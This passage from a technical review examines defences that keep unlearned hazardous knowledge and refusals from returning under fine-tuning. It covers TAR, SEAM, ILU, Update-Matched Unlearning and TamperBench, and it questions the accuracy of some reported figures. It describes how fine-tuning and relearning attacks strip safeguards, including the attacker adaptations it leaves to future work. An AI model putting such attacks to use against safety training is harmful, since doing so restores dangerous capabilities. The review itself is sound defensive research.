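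The results depended on the choice of L_TR. Henderson and Mitchell's method used the negative of the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack, then fell again. Negative entropy worked better. Like MaxEnt, it favours giving every token the same probability, so it penalises a copy that has become confident about hazardous text. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. Entropy also has a maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the outer loop cannot increase it indefinitely.

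### What TAR protects and what it costs

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No unlearning | RMU | RMU after attacks | TAR | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
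| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR stayed near chance in two subjects and rose by seven points in the third. These figures are averages, and TAR protected less consistently against attacks unlike those used in its training.

TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge. Accuracy on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the removed subject fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with about one point for RMU. TAR was also less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping removed knowledge from returning. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

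A ten-point drop could mean that TAR makes a model worse at learning in general. The method's retain loss measures usefulness only on the unmodified model, so the objective does not directly protect the ability to learn new tasks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, where they compare their own defence with other methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six harmless tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), news topics, sentiment, common-sense pronoun resolution, logical inference between sentences, and paraphrase detection. Average accuracy was 86.2% after TAR and 85.5% after NPO alone, so rehearsing attacks did not make the model worse at these tasks than ordinary unlearning did.

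The comparison with the original model is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give its average as 75.0%, but this includes a mathematics score of 0.75%, almost certainly 75% entered as a fraction. Correcting that score raises the average to 87.4%. The unlearned models, including TAR's, then score 18 to 20 points below the original in mathematics and about two points above it on the other five tasks. The uncorrected average would mean that unlearning improved learning by more than ten points.

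They also trained each model until its accuracy stopped improving. A slow learner like model B in the earlier example could reach the same final accuracy and pass this test. The result is therefore better evidence of what a TAR model can eventually learn than of how fast it learns.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

TAR is meant to make an attack fail. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which is meant to make the model useless if a strong attack changes it. SEAM protects a model's refusals rather than removed knowledge, though the mechanism could in principle apply to both.

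Let *g_a* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient on benign ones. An attacker moves the weights by −η*g_a*, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the benign loss by

−η *g_a* · *g_b* = −η ‖*g_a*‖ ‖*g_b*‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is positive, harmful training also improves benign performance. If it is negative, each step towards harmful answers makes benign performance worse. SEAM adds this cosine to its training loss, which pushes the two gradients in opposite directions.

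The full loss has two more terms. One raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model on refusals written by GPT-4o, which keeps it stable. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss, so SEAM estimates them by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how much each gradient changes.

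Wang, Zhu and Wang trained Llama-2-7B this way for 500 steps and then fine-tuned it on benign tasks:

| Model | Sentiment | News topics | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 90.0% | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| SEAM | 94.4% | 89.7% | 17.3% | 43.7% |

So the model remained about as trainable as before on these tasks, but harmful fine-tuning damaged its general abilities. In one test, the attacks used kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training. The strongest attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 77.5% and barely reduced its average on four general tests. In the SEAM model, harmfulness fell to zero and the general average dropped from 50.9% to 26.6%. When Wang, Zhu and Wang removed the cosine term, general scores no longer collapsed under the attacks, which is good evidence that the opposing gradients cause the collapse.

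SEAM gives up trainability in one direction, *g_a*. Fine-tuning can still move the model in that direction, but doing so destroys the abilities that made it worth attacking. Fine-tuning on benign tasks avoids this damage as long as their gradients point elsewhere. The approximation also implies that a step that lowers the benign loss should raise the harmful loss. This may be why the SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts after fine-tuning on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, while the undefended model refused 90%.

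A small amount of harmful data did not trigger the collapse. When a fifth of an otherwise benign training set was harmful, SEAM's harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, and its general score hardly changed. This matters for users who do not know exactly what is in their data.

However, the gradients oppose each other only near the released weights, and training could move the model to a region where they no longer do. In one run with unfamiliar kinds of harm, the harmfulness score reached 11.7% while general performance stayed intact. Wang, Zhu and Wang count a model as compromised at 10%. They mostly leave attacks designed to preserve a model's abilities to future work.

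Removed knowledge would probably be a harder case than refusals. RMU lowered virology scores when it removed hazardous biology, which suggests that the two subjects share features. If their gradients are also similar, a medical researcher who fine-tunes the model on ordinary virology could trigger a trap meant for hazardous biology.

### From invariant risk minimisation to ILU

Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to recover removed knowledge, but they can do so by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used RMU and NPO to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics or news classification. Both methods lost their effect as accuracy on the new task improved. RMU had removed more knowledge at first but lost its effect faster. As in the earlier cases of benign relearning, this suggests that the model retained some structure from the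 removed knowledge.

Their defence, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adapts invariant risk minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed that method in 2019 for models that must work in several environments, such as photographs from different hospitals. The model has two parts, a representation φ and a predictor **w** that computes its answer from φ. Training looks for a φ for which the same **w** is the best possible predictor in every environment. This should make the model less likely to rely on features that help in only one environment.

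Solving this exactly is difficult, because each change to φ changes which **w** is best. The usual shortcut absorbs the whole predictor into the model's weights θ and leaves only a single number *w*, fixed at 1, which multiplies the model's output. If *w* = 1 is already the best value in environment *i*, the loss there has zero slope with respect to *w*. Training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the slopes:

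Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + λ Σᵢ ‖∇_w ℓᵢ(w ∘ θ)‖², evaluated at w = 1

ILU makes two substitutions. It replaces the ordinary loss with an unlearning loss ℓ_u, such as that of NPO or RMU, and treats a fine-tuning dataset *D* as an environment. With one dataset, the objective becomes

ℓ_u(θ) + λ ‖∇_w ℓ(w ∘ θ; D)‖², evaluated at w = 1

Working out the slope for a language model shows what the penalty measures. Let *z_j* be the model's score for token *j*, *p_j* the resulting probability and *y* the correct token. The loss is −w*z_y* + log Σ exp(w*z_j*), so its slope at w = 1 is

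Σ p_j z_j − z_y

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the model always gives two possible answers scores of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The first part of the slope is then about 1.76. If the model's preferred answer is right 88% of the time, the average of *z_y* is also 1.76 and the penalty is zero.

The penalty therefore disappears when the model is, on average, as confident about *D* as its accuracy justifies. This is a much weaker condition than having nothing left to learn from *D*. The model in the example is still wrong 12% of the time, and fine-tuning would still change its weights. The derivation motivates ILU but does not prove that later training won't restore the removed knowledge, so the evidence for ILU has to come from the experiments.

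### Why one unrelated dataset can be enough

A developer cannot know what users will train a model on, so ILU would be of little use if it needed an example of every task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that using GSM8K alone protected against fine-tuning on the other five tasks, and using only news classification or only pronoun resolution also worked.

They explain this by comparing directions in weight space. The unlearning direction runs from the original weights to the unlearned ones, and the fine-tuning direction runs from the original weights to those obtained by fine-tuning on the new task. For NPO, the cosine between these directions was −0.92, so they were almost opposite. Fine-tuning the NPO model then moved its weights partly back toward their original values, with a cosine of −0.41 between that movement and the unlearning direction. With ILU the cosine was 0.09, so the two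 were nearly perpendicular.

If many kinds of fine-tuning undo unlearning by moving the model back in a similar way, a penalty that blocks this movement for one task will also help with others. That would explain why mathematics is a useful stand-in for news or film reviews. But the cosines describe the models after training, so they do not show how penalizing a single slope produced them.

Using the forget set as *D* worked less well, probably because the two parts of the objective then conflict. The unlearning loss makes answers on the forget set worse, but making them better can reduce the penalty. Combining three datasets did not help, perhaps because unlearning then had to remain compatible with three tasks.

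### How much ILU preserves

The table gives averages over the six fine-tuning tasks. Forget quality is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so random guessing scores 0.75. The middle column averages forget quality over three points during fine-tuning.

| Method | Forget quality before | Forget quality during fine-tuning | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
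| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 82.3% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 81.2% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the gain over RMU as 23%, but it is 23 percentage points, from 0.42 to 0.65. Relative to the original model, RMU kept about a sixth of its unlearning effect, while RMU with ILU kept about nine-tenths. Accuracy on the new tasks was practically the same. After the same number of epochs, ILU's accuracy was generally at least as high as the baselines', so the extra resistance does not seem to come from slower learning. These results are closer to selective resistance than anything shown for TAR.

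These figures understate how easily the removed knowledge could be recovered. After one training pass over 60 examples from the forget set, forget quality fell from 0.68 to 0.36 for RMU, the original model's level, and to 0.54 for RMU with ILU. A defence that shapes the curvature of the loss did better, at 0.60. The experiment had no control model that had never learned the material, but 60 examples are unlikely to have taught the RMU model everything it regained. ILU seems to make the remaining knowledge harder to reactivate, but not to remove all of it.

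In a second test, the researchers removed BBC news articles from a Llama-2 model that had learned them. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.4 for reproducing the text word for word. NPO lowered this to 2.5, but fine-tuning on pronoun resolution raised it to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at zero after the same fine-tuning. This is a little suspicious, since any fluent continuation of a news story should share some words with the real one. On questions about the articles' content, the gap between the two methods after fine-tuning was smaller, with scores of 65.0 for NPO and 48.7 for ILU.

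ILU also takes much less computation than rehearsing attacks, as TAR does. In the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU and TAR both had an average forget quality of 0.70 during benign fine-tuning, compared with 0.61 for NPO. ILU took 118 minutes to train and TAR took 7,442, or about five days. But ILU was designed for benign fine-tuning, and the comparison left out the deliberate attacks that TAR uses its extra computation to prepare for.

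### How long the defences last

Developers of defences usually choose the attacks they test against, and small changes to an attack can change the result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering under the same rules. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing general ability by more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack would count as a success even if it ruined the model, which SEAM is designed to cause.

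Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model, including five with added defences, reached at least 0.74 under some attack. The released version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A model that knows less also gives less convincing harmful advice, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from lost ability.

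Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Under deliberate attack, four of the seven changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. One of those four was SDD, which, like SEAM, aims to degrade a model under harmful training. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Defences did better when the researchers limited attacks to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned the defences for that threat. One defence, Booster, then reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore reduce accidental damage even where they do little against a determined attacker.

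These tests concern refusals, so their results do not apply directly to TAR's work on WMDP or to ILU. A model that refuses still has the harmful knowledge, while successful unlearning would leave less of it to recover.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach a similar conclusion about unlearning. They write that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. They put the best tamper resistance confirmed by researchers other than a defence's developers at around several hundred steps. Both figures are far below the thousands or tens of thousands of examples that developers often report for their own defences.

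The second figure is close to the 500 steps in most of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks, so their result is a plausible upper limit. Casper and colleagues add that longer-lasting methods tend to damage general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, starting tamper-resistance training during pretraining, and studying models that never learned a subject to guide the design of better objectives.

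The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor measure of an attack's cost. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a larger obstacle for an attacker, but Casper and colleagues are unsure how much this matters.

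## Update-Matched Unlearning as a direct test of the trade-off

Few of the studies so far measured both the return of removed content and the learning of new tasks. Li, Tao and colleagues measured both on the same released models in *Not All Change Is Damage*, a preprint from October 2026. They also proposed a reason why some defences make a model worse at learning, and designed a defence, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), to avoid the problem. When they added UMU to GD, much less of the removed content returned, and the model became slightly better at learning to sort news stories.

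### What earlier defences leave unchecked

TAR checks the model's usefulness only before the simulated attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later rehearsal method that allows MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point during unlearning. Neither check would detect a model that responds weakly to all later training.

Li, Tao and colleagues therefore check the model after an update, meaning a short stretch of further training. The developer can aim to keep the updated model close to an undefended model that has had the same update, or close to its own behaviour before the update. The second option works against useful learning, because further training is supposed to change a model and the defence would pull its answers back to what they were.

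### Two references for the same model

Let θ₀ be the weights after base unlearning, *E* the change made by the defence and Δ the change made by an update. The defended model after the update has weights θ₀ + *E* + Δ. The pre-update reference is θ₀, and the update-matched reference is θ₀ + Δ.

The retention loss measures how far the defended model is from the reference on the retain set. It is the distillation loss that Lee and colleagues used, with the reference as the teacher. Let *q* be the probability that the reference assigns to a token and *p* the probability that the updated defended model assigns to it.

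Before the defence has changed anything, *E* is zero and the updated model is identical to the matched reference, so the loss is zero. If the pre-update reference is used instead, the loss is above zero as soon as the update has changed any prediction on the retain set. When Li, Tao and colleagues trained an undefended model for ten ordinary steps, its distance from the pre-update reference kept growing.

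This led them to propose the reference-timing hypothesis, that if two defences suppress the removed content about equally well, the one trained with the matched reference should leave the model better able to learn.

### The extra push towards old answers

The gradient of the retention loss with respect to the model's score for a token is *p* − *q*. The two references differ only in *q*, so their gradients differ by a single term:

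∇L_old = ∇L_match + average of Jᵀ(q_Δ − q₀)

Here q₀ and q_Δ are the reference's probabilities before and after the update, and *J* holds the derivatives of the defended model's token scores with respect to the weights the defence can change. The extra term depends on how much the update changed the reference's predictions, and is zero if it changed none of them.

Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.70, and the defence has lowered it to 0.65. With the matched reference, the gradient for that token's score is 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so training raises the score a little. With the pre-update reference, it is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, so training lowers the score. The two gradients differ by 0.20, the same amount by which the update raised the token's probability.

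This does not yet show that undoing the change makes new tasks harder to learn. Li, Tao and colleagues therefore calculated what one small training step on the retention loss does to the loss on a new task. To a first approximation, the new-task loss changes by

−ηλ ‖g‖ ‖g_task‖ cos φ

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight on the retention loss, *g* is the retention gradient, *g_task* is the new task's gradient and φ is the angle between them. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the new task harder. Lowering λ makes the step smaller but cannot change its sign.

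During one defence run with GD on a Llama model, the cosine, measured at 21 points, stayed negative with the pre-update reference and approached zero with the matched reference. A single step on the retention loss raised the new-task loss with the pre-update reference but hardly changed it with the matched one.

One weakness of this argument is that the updates in UMU come from relearning the removed content, not from learning new tasks. Li, Tao and colleagues treat the effect of these updates on the retain set as ordinary learning because the retain set contains none of the removed facts. But relearning a few facts could also damage other answers, and the matched reference would then train the defended model to reproduce that damage. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

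### Recording an update and replaying it

UMU starts from a model that has already been through base unlearning. The training program keeps a frozen copy of this model as the teacher and trains a student, which starts out identical. It repeats these steps 100 times:

1. It copies the student and trains the copy on removed answers for 20 steps, recording the total weight change after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
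2. It adds each recorded change to both the student and the teacher.
3. It measures the base method's forget loss on the updated student, and the distance between the updated student and the updated teacher on the retain set.
4. It averages these losses over the three recorded changes and adjusts the student's defence weights to reduce them.

In symbols, each round takes one step to reduce

⅓ Σₖ [L_F(θ₀ + E + Δₖ) + λ L_match(θ₀ + E + Δₖ)]

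where L_F is the forget loss and *k* is 5, 10 or 20. If the updated teacher has recovered a removed answer, the student does not learn to copy it, because the comparison covers only the retain set.

Both the rehearsed attack and the defence use LoRA, which adds *sBA* to each weight matrix it adapts, where *B* and *A* are small trainable matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. The recorded change is therefore *s*(BₖAₖ − B₀A₀), which the program can add to any model with the same architecture.

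Training the teacher separately on the same data would not work as well. Its weights differ from the student's, so it would follow a different path even with the same random seed, and some of the resulting gap would look like an effect of the defence. Recording several points also matters because a model can resist only the first few steps of an attack, as happened when Tamirisa and colleagues tried one version of their rehearsal loss.

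Like TAR, UMU treats the recorded changes as fixed and does not compute gradients through the simulated attack. Unlearning with NPO and UMU together took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

In the last stage, the program trains a copy of each of the student's last five checkpoints on news classification for ten steps and uses the results to choose which checkpoint to release. It then merges the defence into that checkpoint's weights, so the released model has no extra parts.

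### Results for gradient difference

Li, Tao and colleagues added UMU to four unlearning methods (GD, RMU, NPO and KLUE) and tested them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. On TOFU, the models had to forget the answers to 40 questions about two invented authors and retain the answers to the other 3,960. On FaithUn, they had to forget 5% of the facts about real people.

The table shows results for GD on TOFU with Llama. The relearning columns give the highest overlap with the true answers after retraining, on a scale from 0 to 100. The harmful attack used 10% of the available forget questions. The original model reached 86.72% on news classification.

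| Defence added to GD | Harmful relearning | Benign relearning | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.41 | 20.98 | 82.03% |
| Pre-update reference, no checkpoint selection | 25.58 | 19.38 | 76.17% |
| Pre-update reference, with selection | 23.89 | 18.62 | 78.91% |
| Matched reference, no selection | 24.52 | 18.83 | 82.42% |
| Matched reference, with selection (full UMU) | 24.98 | 19.08 | 85.16% |

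GD's score was 19.32 at release, so harmful retraining raised it by about 26 points. With UMU, the score rose by less than seven points. After the same retraining, the GD model recovered the fact that the author's father was a florist, but the UMU model still gave the father's occupation as pearl merchant.

The pre-update reference with selection resisted relearning slightly better than full UMU, but its news accuracy was three points lower than with GD alone and more than six lower than with full UMU. A developer who measured only relearning would have missed this loss and preferred it. It looks like model B in the earlier invented example, which resisted relearning partly because it was slow to learn anything. The same pattern appeared in the other three combinations of model and dataset, where the pre-update reference left accuracy two to three points below GD's even with selection.

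The table also suggests that most of UMU's gain over GD comes from selection. Without selection, the matched reference brought accuracy to 82.42%, only 0.39 points above GD, so the reference seems to keep the defence from harming plasticity. GD did not go through a similar selection, and choosing among several GD checkpoints by the same ten-step trial might have raised its accuracy too.

These results also may not imply much about earlier defences. The pre-update variant compares the updated student with an old model, whereas TAR makes no comparison after the update. TAR's retain loss may fail to detect a loss of plasticity, but it does not penalise the changes an update makes. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on six tasks, it did about as well as a model with ordinary NPO unlearning. Li, Tao and colleagues did not test TAR or ILU.

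### How reliable are the accuracy figures?

Li, Tao and colleagues say they averaged new-task accuracy over three runs and used 7,600 test articles for news classification. But all 28 news accuracies for the original models and for GD, RMU and KLUE, with and without UMU, match multiples of 1/256 after rounding. Averages over three runs of 7,600 articles would almost never all do this, so the figures look like they came from single runs on 256 articles.

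If so, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points. UMU would have 218 correct answers to GD's 210, a difference that could easily be chance in a single comparison. The difference between the two references, 218 against 202, would be harder to attribute to chance, especially since a similar gap appeared in all four settings.

A second pattern is that selection raised accuracy by almost the same amount with either reference. On TOFU with Llama, the gain was 2.74 points with both the pre-update reference and the matched one. In the other settings, the two gains were 1.94 and 1.95, 2.34 and 2.35, and 2.74 and 2.74. Separately trained models rarely agree so closely, especially when the measurement is this coarse. Li, Tao and colleagues do not comment on either pattern. The exact size of the effects is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

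### Changing the retention weight

The pre-update reference might have done badly only because its weight, λ, was too high. To check, Li, Tao and colleagues varied λ while keeping selection in place. Each cell below gives harmful relearning at 10%, then news accuracy.

| Retention weight λ | Pre-update reference | Matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.12 / 81.44% | 42.87 / 82.61% |
| 0.3 | 31.06 / 80.32% | 30.11 / 83.72% |
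| 1 | 23.89 / 78.91% | 24.98 / 85.16% |
| 3 | 9.74 / 74.36% | 11.32 / 84.62% |

With the pre-update reference, less relearning always came with lower accuracy, and going from the smallest weight to the largest lowered accuracy by seven points. With the matched reference, accuracy rose and then dipped slightly as the weight increased, and even at a weight of 3 it was above GD's 82.03%. At every weight, the two references allowed similar amounts of relearning but differed in accuracy, by about one point at 0.1 and ten points at 3. This comparison tests the hypothesis directly, and it supports the idea that the trade-off between resistance and plasticity depends on how a developer trains the defence.

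The relearning scores are harder to explain. In UMU, the forget loss is supposed to suppress removed answers, and its weight was the same in every row. It should have worked at least as well at a retention weight of 0.1 as at 3, because the retention term competed with it less. But at 0.1 the model relearned almost as much as with GD alone, and relearning fell only as the retention weight rose. The matched teacher had received the relearning update, so matching it more closely should not have opposed that update. Something other than the stated mechanism may be producing much of the resistance to relearning.

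The scores at a weight of 3 are also suspiciously low. Randomly mismatched TOFU questions and answers overlap by about 20, and these models scored about 18 at release. After retraining on true answers, they scored 10 to 11, which is lower than a plausible wrong answer would score. The models may have begun to give very short or broken answers about the removed authors. Reading their answers would show whether they did, but the published examples come from other models.

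### Learning and relearning in a single run

Testing relearning and new-task learning separately can fail to reveal that a model resists relearning only because it has not yet learned much. Li, Tao and colleagues therefore trained three models on news classification for 891 steps and, at 24 points, tested both each model's classification accuracy and its answers about the removed authors.

All three started at about 61% accuracy. After 20 steps, the UMU model was behind the GD model, but by step 50 it had overtaken it. The model trained with the pre-update reference had fallen behind GD by then. The final figures were:

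| Model | News accuracy | Rise in overlap with removed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 82.03% | 2.86 |
| GD with pre-update reference | 78.91% | 0.32 |
| GD with UMU | 85.16% | 0.88 |

The UMU model learned more than the GD model during the same run and recovered less, so its resistance did not come from slower learning. Compared with the other defended model, UMU learned more but also recovered 0.56 points more. This comparison is less informative because, with at most 40 answers, a few changed words could account for the difference in recovery.

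The test was also easy. Even the GD model recovered very little, because sorting news has little in common with questions about invented authors. Yoon and colleagues found that questions in the same form as the removed ones restore far more. A new task in that form, such as naming other authors from their birthplaces, would be a harder test of UMU.

### Do base methods that learn better also relearn faster?

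This table also compares plasticity with relearning, this time across the four base methods on TOFU with Llama. The relearning columns again use 10% of the forget questions.

| Base method | Relearning | Relearning with UMU | News | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.15 | 15.13 | 83.50% | 93.35% | 86.88% | 38.89% |
| KLUE | 43.71 | 24.04 | 81.25% | 92.66% | 84.63% | 38.13% |
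| GD | 45.41 | 24.98 | 82.03% | 92.43% | 85.41% | 36.69% |
| RMU | 87.97 | 52.34 | 79.69% | 92.78% | 83.07% | 39.95% |

The accuracy columns are for the base methods without UMU. On news classification, NPO learned best and relearned least, while RMU learned worst and relearned most. The methods rank in the same order of accuracy on paraphrase matching. If greater plasticity made removed content return faster, the methods that learned best should have relearned most.

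The result is different for mathematics, where RMU, the method that relearned most, scored highest. RMU came second on sentiment. The relationship therefore depends on which task is used to measure plasticity, and the methods often differ by only one or two points.

Four methods are too few to establish a trend. The news accuracy and relearning rankings are exact opposites except that GD and KLUE are swapped, and two unrelated rankings of four items would be at least that close to opposite one time in six. NPO also had the highest news accuracy and the lowest relearning in the other three settings, but those settings use the same four methods, so they are not independent evidence about methods in general.

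The methods also differ in much more than plasticity. RMU changes only a few layers, and Li, Tao and colleagues attribute its high relearning to the parameters it leaves unchanged. This explanation is based on residual structure and would apply whether RMU left the model good or bad at learning.

Results on hazardous knowledge show the opposite pattern, with the better learner also relearning more of what was removed. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on news classification, the RMU model reached 93.2% and the NPO model 91.8%, but RMU lost more of its unlearning. The two studies used different models, datasets and measures, so neither ranking seems to be a fixed property of the methods.

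NPO's strong result on TOFU may also reflect a weak attack. The attack used at most four questions, ten per cent of the 40, and restored nothing: NPO's score afterwards was 18.15, slightly below its score at release. Larger attacks on WMDP did much more damage. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), NPO's forget quality fell from 0.74 to 0.57 after training on 20 examples and to 0.39 after 40. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 60 examples, it fell from 0.52 to 0.37, about the level of the original model.

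That study also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes the loss flatter around the unlearned weights, helped NPO resist relearning. But in Li, Tao and colleagues' TOFU test, it made NPO less resistant, raising its score from 18.15 to 22.56.

The NPO figures also call for caution because at least one model's scores may not be independent measurements. Li, Tao and colleagues report twelve forgetting and relearning scores on TOFU for NPO alone, NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation and NPO with UMU. Each score is exactly 0.68 higher for Qwen than for Llama, and two models from different developers would not normally differ by a constant amount.

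The comparison of base methods can therefore show only that high plasticity and fast relearning need not go together. It cannot show that plasticity protects a model or has no effect. Comparing one base method with and without UMU is more informative, because both models start from the same unlearned weights. In all 16 combinations of base method, model and dataset, UMU lowered relearning and raised accuracy on all four new tasks.

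### Checking the headline averages

According to the abstract, UMU improves all four base methods, on average reducing harmful relearning by 30.4 points and benign relearning by 9.9, and raising new-task accuracy by 3.5. All three averages exclude NPO. The 30.4-point figure is the average for GD, RMU and KLUE across attacks using 10% and 30% of the forget questions. Elsewhere, Li, Tao and colleagues report 28.8 points, which is the average for the 10% attack alone.

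| Average change with UMU | GD, RMU and KLUE | All four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful relearning, both attack sizes | −30.4 | −23.5 |
| Benign relearning | −9.9 | −8.4 |
| News accuracy | +3.5 | +3.2 |

The contributions and conclusion still describe three base methods, so NPO may have been added late without the averages being updated. Including NPO greatly lowers the first average because NPO had relearned so little that UMU could improve it by only about three points.

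The 3.5-point gain covers only news classification, the task that UMU also uses to choose a checkpoint, though the selection and test articles were separate. UMU seems to help with other kinds of task too, even though it selects models for learning news classification quickly. Averaged over all four methods, the gains were 2.5 points for sentiment, 3.5 for paraphrase matching and 3.3 for mathematics.

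Much of the reduction in relearning comes from FaithUn, where benign relearning fell by about 16 points for the three methods in the abstract, compared with only three points on TOFU. FaithUn scores are hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice and every unlearned model got all the forget questions wrong at release. The threshold for successful unlearning was 33%, which suggests that guessing would score about that much. A model that never picks the right answer can probably still recognise it. After harmful retraining, the UMU models scored between 4.5% and 24.6%, still below the threshold, so they may have still known the right answers and kept avoiding them.

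### Where UMU still fails

RMU remained easy to reverse on TOFU even with UMU, which lowered its relearning score from 87.97 to 52.34, still above GD's score without any defence. Retraining on 30% of the forget questions raised RMU's score with UMU to 58.22. Li, Tao and colleagues acknowledge that UMU depends on how well the base method forgets. If RMU leaves most of the knowledge in place, 20-step rehearsals apparently cannot make all of it hard to recover.

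They also list heavy reliance on low-rank updates as a limitation. UMU rehearses only LoRA attacks, but an attacker can change every weight. On TOFU with Llama, UMU still reduced relearning for all four base methods when attacks changed every weight, but they did not run this test on Qwen or FaithUn. In a smaller test on WMDP and news or book text from the MUSE benchmark, adding UMU to RMU reduced relearning and improved learning of news classification, but slightly lowered retained knowledge and general ability.

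Both models have only three or four billion parameters, and each unlearned model needs its own rehearsal. Li, Tao and colleagues leave attacks adapted to UMU for future work. An attacker could, for example, train for much longer than the 20 steps that UMU rehearses, or first disturb the weights slightly, as Lee and colleagues did.

The experiments also lack a control model that never learned the removed facts, like the one Lee and colleagues used. Training such a control on the same few forget questions would show how much of GD's 45.41 comes from learning the answers' wording for the first time. Applying UMU to the control as well would show whether the defence specifically blocks the return of old knowledge or makes any facts about those two authors hard to learn.

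## Making only the removed knowledge slow to relearn

Li, Tao and colleagues protected new learning by changing the reference model that their defence trains against. Other researchers try to shape the loss so that training progresses slowly on the removed knowledge and at normal speed on everything else. The mathematics works well for simple models but is harder to apply to language models and to attackers who can choose how they train.

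### How curvature sets the speed of learning

Take a model with two weights, *x* and *y*, and the loss

L = ½(σ₁x² + σ₂y²), with σ₁ larger than σ₂

The curvatures σ₁ and σ₂ measure how sharply the loss bends in each direction. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − ησ₁ and *y* by 1 − ησ₂. If η is above 2/σ₁, *x* grows at every step and training diverges, so the steep direction limits the learning rate. At η = 1/σ₁, *x* reaches zero in one step, but *y* only shrinks to 1 − σ₂/σ₁ times its previous size.

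The ratio κ = σ₁/σ₂ is the condition number. In a larger model, the curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and κ is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Since *y* shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, reducing it a hundredfold takes

ln 100 ÷ −ln(1 − 1/κ)

steps. That is about 44 steps at κ = 10 and about 4,600 at κ = 1,000.

If the loss were equally steep in every direction, an attacker could adjust the learning rate η to suit it, raising η if the loss was flat and lowering it if the loss was steep. This doesn't help much when one direction is steep and another is flat. At κ = 1,000, an attacker who raises η almost to its limit, to 1.9/σ₁, still needs about 2,400 steps.

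### Raising the condition number for one task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this ratio to define model immunisation, which makes a model hard to fine-tune on a harmful task but not on others. They analysed an attacker who freezes the part of the model that computes features and trains only a linear classifier on top.

Suppose the features are the inputs multiplied by a matrix θ, and the classifier minimises squared error. The Hessian is then proportional to θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX describes how the attacker's inputs X vary. The developer cannot change K but can choose θ. For the model to be immunised, its κ on the harmful data must be much larger than on the raw inputs, its κ on the original training task must be no larger than on the raw inputs, and it must still perform well on that task.

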